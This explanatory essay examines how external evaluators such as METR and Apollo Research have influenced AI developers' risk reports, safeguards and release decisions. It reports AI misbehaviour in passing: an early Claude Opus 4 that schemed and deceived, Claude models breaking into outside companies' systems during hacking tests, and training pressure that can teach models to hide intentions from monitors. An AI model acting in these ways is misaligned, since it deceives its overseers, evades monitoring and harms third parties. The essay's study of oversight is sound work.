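Two of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten the experts' scores, so a high score on it might have decided whether a model belonged in OpenAI's "High" category of danger. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated the scores and reran the models. It also added procedures with deliberate errors to the hostile training. OpenAI was not just picking the advice that suited it, since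 fixing the test made the models look less dangerous but the extra training was likely to make gpt-oss look more dangerous.

OpenAI carried out five urgent recommendations in full, all of which affected only how it ran and reported the experiments. It did not fully carry out the sixth, METR's request for clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that takes in test results, threat models and available safeguards. Published criteria would have limited OpenAI's freedom over later releases as well as this one.

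Outsiders almost certainly changed these tests, because OpenAI itself says assessors' feedback altered the final training process. But METR was one of several reviewers, so others may deserve some of the credit.

The adoption rate should also be interpreted cautiously, because OpenAI had told reviewers that a recommendation was in scope only if the company could carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of its guidelines also invited advice on mitigations, but the final version did not, and OpenAI did not adopt METR's one suggestion of that kind. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. A result in the "High" range might have made OpenAI reconsider the release, but METR had no occasion during the review to advise against it.

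### An answer that changed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records an unusually clear case of an evaluator's question leading to a developer's correction. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about Claude Opus 4, including that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the reasoning that monitors read.

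Anthropic first indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report, and later described publicly how it had dealt with such pressure in three of its models.

Anthropic would probably have published the original claim if METR had not asked a follow-up question. But METR could not have found the error alone. It had wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, and had done only one interview by the time it finished. If Anthropic had repeated its first answer, METR would have had little evidence to dispute it.

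Anthropic made other changes. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic may have resolved more than the drop in the totals. METR had also advised against unnecessary pressure on models' reasoning, and found it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps towards avoiding it in future models. If Anthropic took those steps, the review affected how it trains models, which matters much more than a change to the report's text. The report's main conclusion, that the risk of sabotage was very low, stayed the same, and METR agreed with it.

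An evaluator can also have an effect before it finds anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had left some transcripts out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The omitted transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Someone might eventually have noticed the gap without METR's involvement.

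### Two versions of one review

METR's dispute with Anthropic over Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows which objections a developer can settle by editing the report. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests were no longer informative because they had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

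METR pointed out that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, a difference that matters a great deal when the risk is catastrophic. Five employees had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

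METR also objected to the reasoning, because Anthropic had considered only whether AI could take over research completely. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two reviews. In the original, METR assessed the report as it stood, and in the updated one, it assessed the report with the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. METR dropped two objections from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer, which METR had classed as a significant issue, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, which was a minor one. METR recommends that readers use the original.

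The objections to the survey's design and to the reasoning appear in both versions. Anthropic could not have met them by rewording, since a better survey would have meant asking the staff again. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating research in a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

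Publishing two versions of a review lets readers see what the developer was ready to change, which is close to a before-and-after record of the evaluator's influence. METR had done the same in March for its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. However, in the updated review, METR credits the developer for edits the developer has yet to make. METR promised a further update if the revised report differed in ways that affected its opinion.

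Anthropic may have acted on some of the larger criticisms in its next report. METR had recommended more use of leading indicators, which show a change in the pace of research before finished models do, and the August report cited some. But Anthropic was already monitoring the pace of improvement in February, so the idea was not new to it.

### The August report

METR published reviews of two sections of that August report, on very different terms.

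| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | Automated research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The internal version and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto the review or redact any of it | Could redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Some, with the important ones described in the review |

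Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They began it before Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced wider access for METR, and worked under the older terms. After Anthropic commented, they changed some wording but none of their conclusions. According to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It did so two months before the review appeared, so the published review can't have been the reason.

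Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI helps to double the pace of progress. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private version implied a factor of 1.97.

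A figure that close to 2 isn't enough to determine whether the July models crossed the threshold. METR's separate estimate of the speed-up since October 2025, which thezvi quotes, ranged from about 1.3 to 3. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

METR published on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold.

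The order of events doesn't establish that METR prompted this. Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the same filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also said that it based its decision on what it expected from future models, whereas METR had reviewed models that existed in July. But Anthropic had seen METR's text before publication, since it had redacted parts of it, so METR could have influenced the earlier warning too. On 2 November Anthropic had also added an admission that it had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. That is consistent with METR's criticism, but Anthropic could equally have reached it by re-examining its own data.

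Anthropic's forecasts would help outsiders judge how much METR's work contributed, but Zinner notes that forecasts for future models were among the evidence Anthropic did not let METR publish. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a report on the company's own analysis, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic's policy for this threshold includes recording critical development work and using AI to search the records for threats from staff or AI systems. If METR helped bring about these measures, its review changed a safeguard, but so far the visible change is to a document.

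### Safeguards and releases

The best evidence that evaluators change safeguards comes from tests in which they find a specific flaw. For example, SecureBio reported weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI then fixed them. OpenAI might have made the same fix anyway, but the discovery, the warning and the retest all happened within three weeks. Such a fix is also relatively easy for a developer to accept, because it doesn't have to change the launch date.

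The effect of advice against a release is much harder to trace. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic attributed the behaviour largely to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it said it had since reduced. It then released a later version.

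Apollo's advice applied to an early version that Anthropic never released, and Anthropic said its own staff had seen similar behaviour in other early versions. This was therefore not quite a case of a company releasing a model against an evaluator's advice, or of a company holding a model back until it had fixed the fault. Apollo may have added urgency to repairs that were already under way. A second test, on the version that customers got, would have shown whether Apollo still objected, but the advice in the system card covers only the early version.

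Apollo's work did reach another evaluator. During the sabotage review that summer, Anthropic gave METR permission to discuss with Apollo what it had seen.

A clearer case of delay came in 2026, though no evaluator was named as the cause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it offered them only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. He was answering a critic and wanted to show that the company makes sacrifices of its own accord, so he had little reason to mention outside advice even if there was some. The delay shows that a developer will sometimes sacrifice a lot for safety, but not that an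 evaluator can make it do so.

OpenAI claims more influence for its assessors. Its 2025 account of external testing set out to explain how their work had "shaped deployment decisions". The most specific change it describes was to the testing in the gpt-oss experiments. The post names no release that OpenAI postponed because of an assessor's work, though an evaluator could still have had real authority over a deployment decision if OpenAI had no view of its own and relied on the evaluator's judgement.

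### What the public record leaves out

The public record can make evaluators look weaker than they are. Suppose an evaluator warns a developer about ten serious flaws, and the developer quietly fixes eight before release. If the evaluator's report covers only the released model, readers will see the two remaining flaws and may conclude that the developer doesn't listen. A warning that leads a company to drop a model may leave no public trace, because unreleased models have no system cards.

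The record can also make evaluators look more influential than they are. Developers have much more reason to publicise advice they took than advice they refused, and where they control publication they can keep refusals quiet. The advice they take may also be easy to follow. Suppose an evaluator makes 15 recommendations that are easy to adopt and five that are hard, and the developer adopts 12 of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. The developer can truthfully announce that it adopted 60% of the advice. If it would have made seven of those 12 changes anyway, the evaluator caused only five small changes.

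The time limit in the gpt-oss review had a similar effect without any bad faith, since OpenAI needed advice it could use before a launch. Advice that would have taken three months to implement never counted as rejected. Evaluators may also narrow their own advice if they start to treat a high adoption rate as a sign of success.

A developer could show how much its evaluators influence it by recording its provisional release decision and planned safeguards before it opens the evaluator's report, then recording its final decision and the reasons for any change. A third party could hold both records and publish yearly totals without revealing secrets. If the public learned, for example, that the decision had changed in four of 30 releases, it would know far more about evaluators' influence than it can learn from system cards. The totals would still miss problems that a developer fixed because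 it knew an evaluator was coming, such as the gap Anthropic noticed while collecting transcripts for METR.
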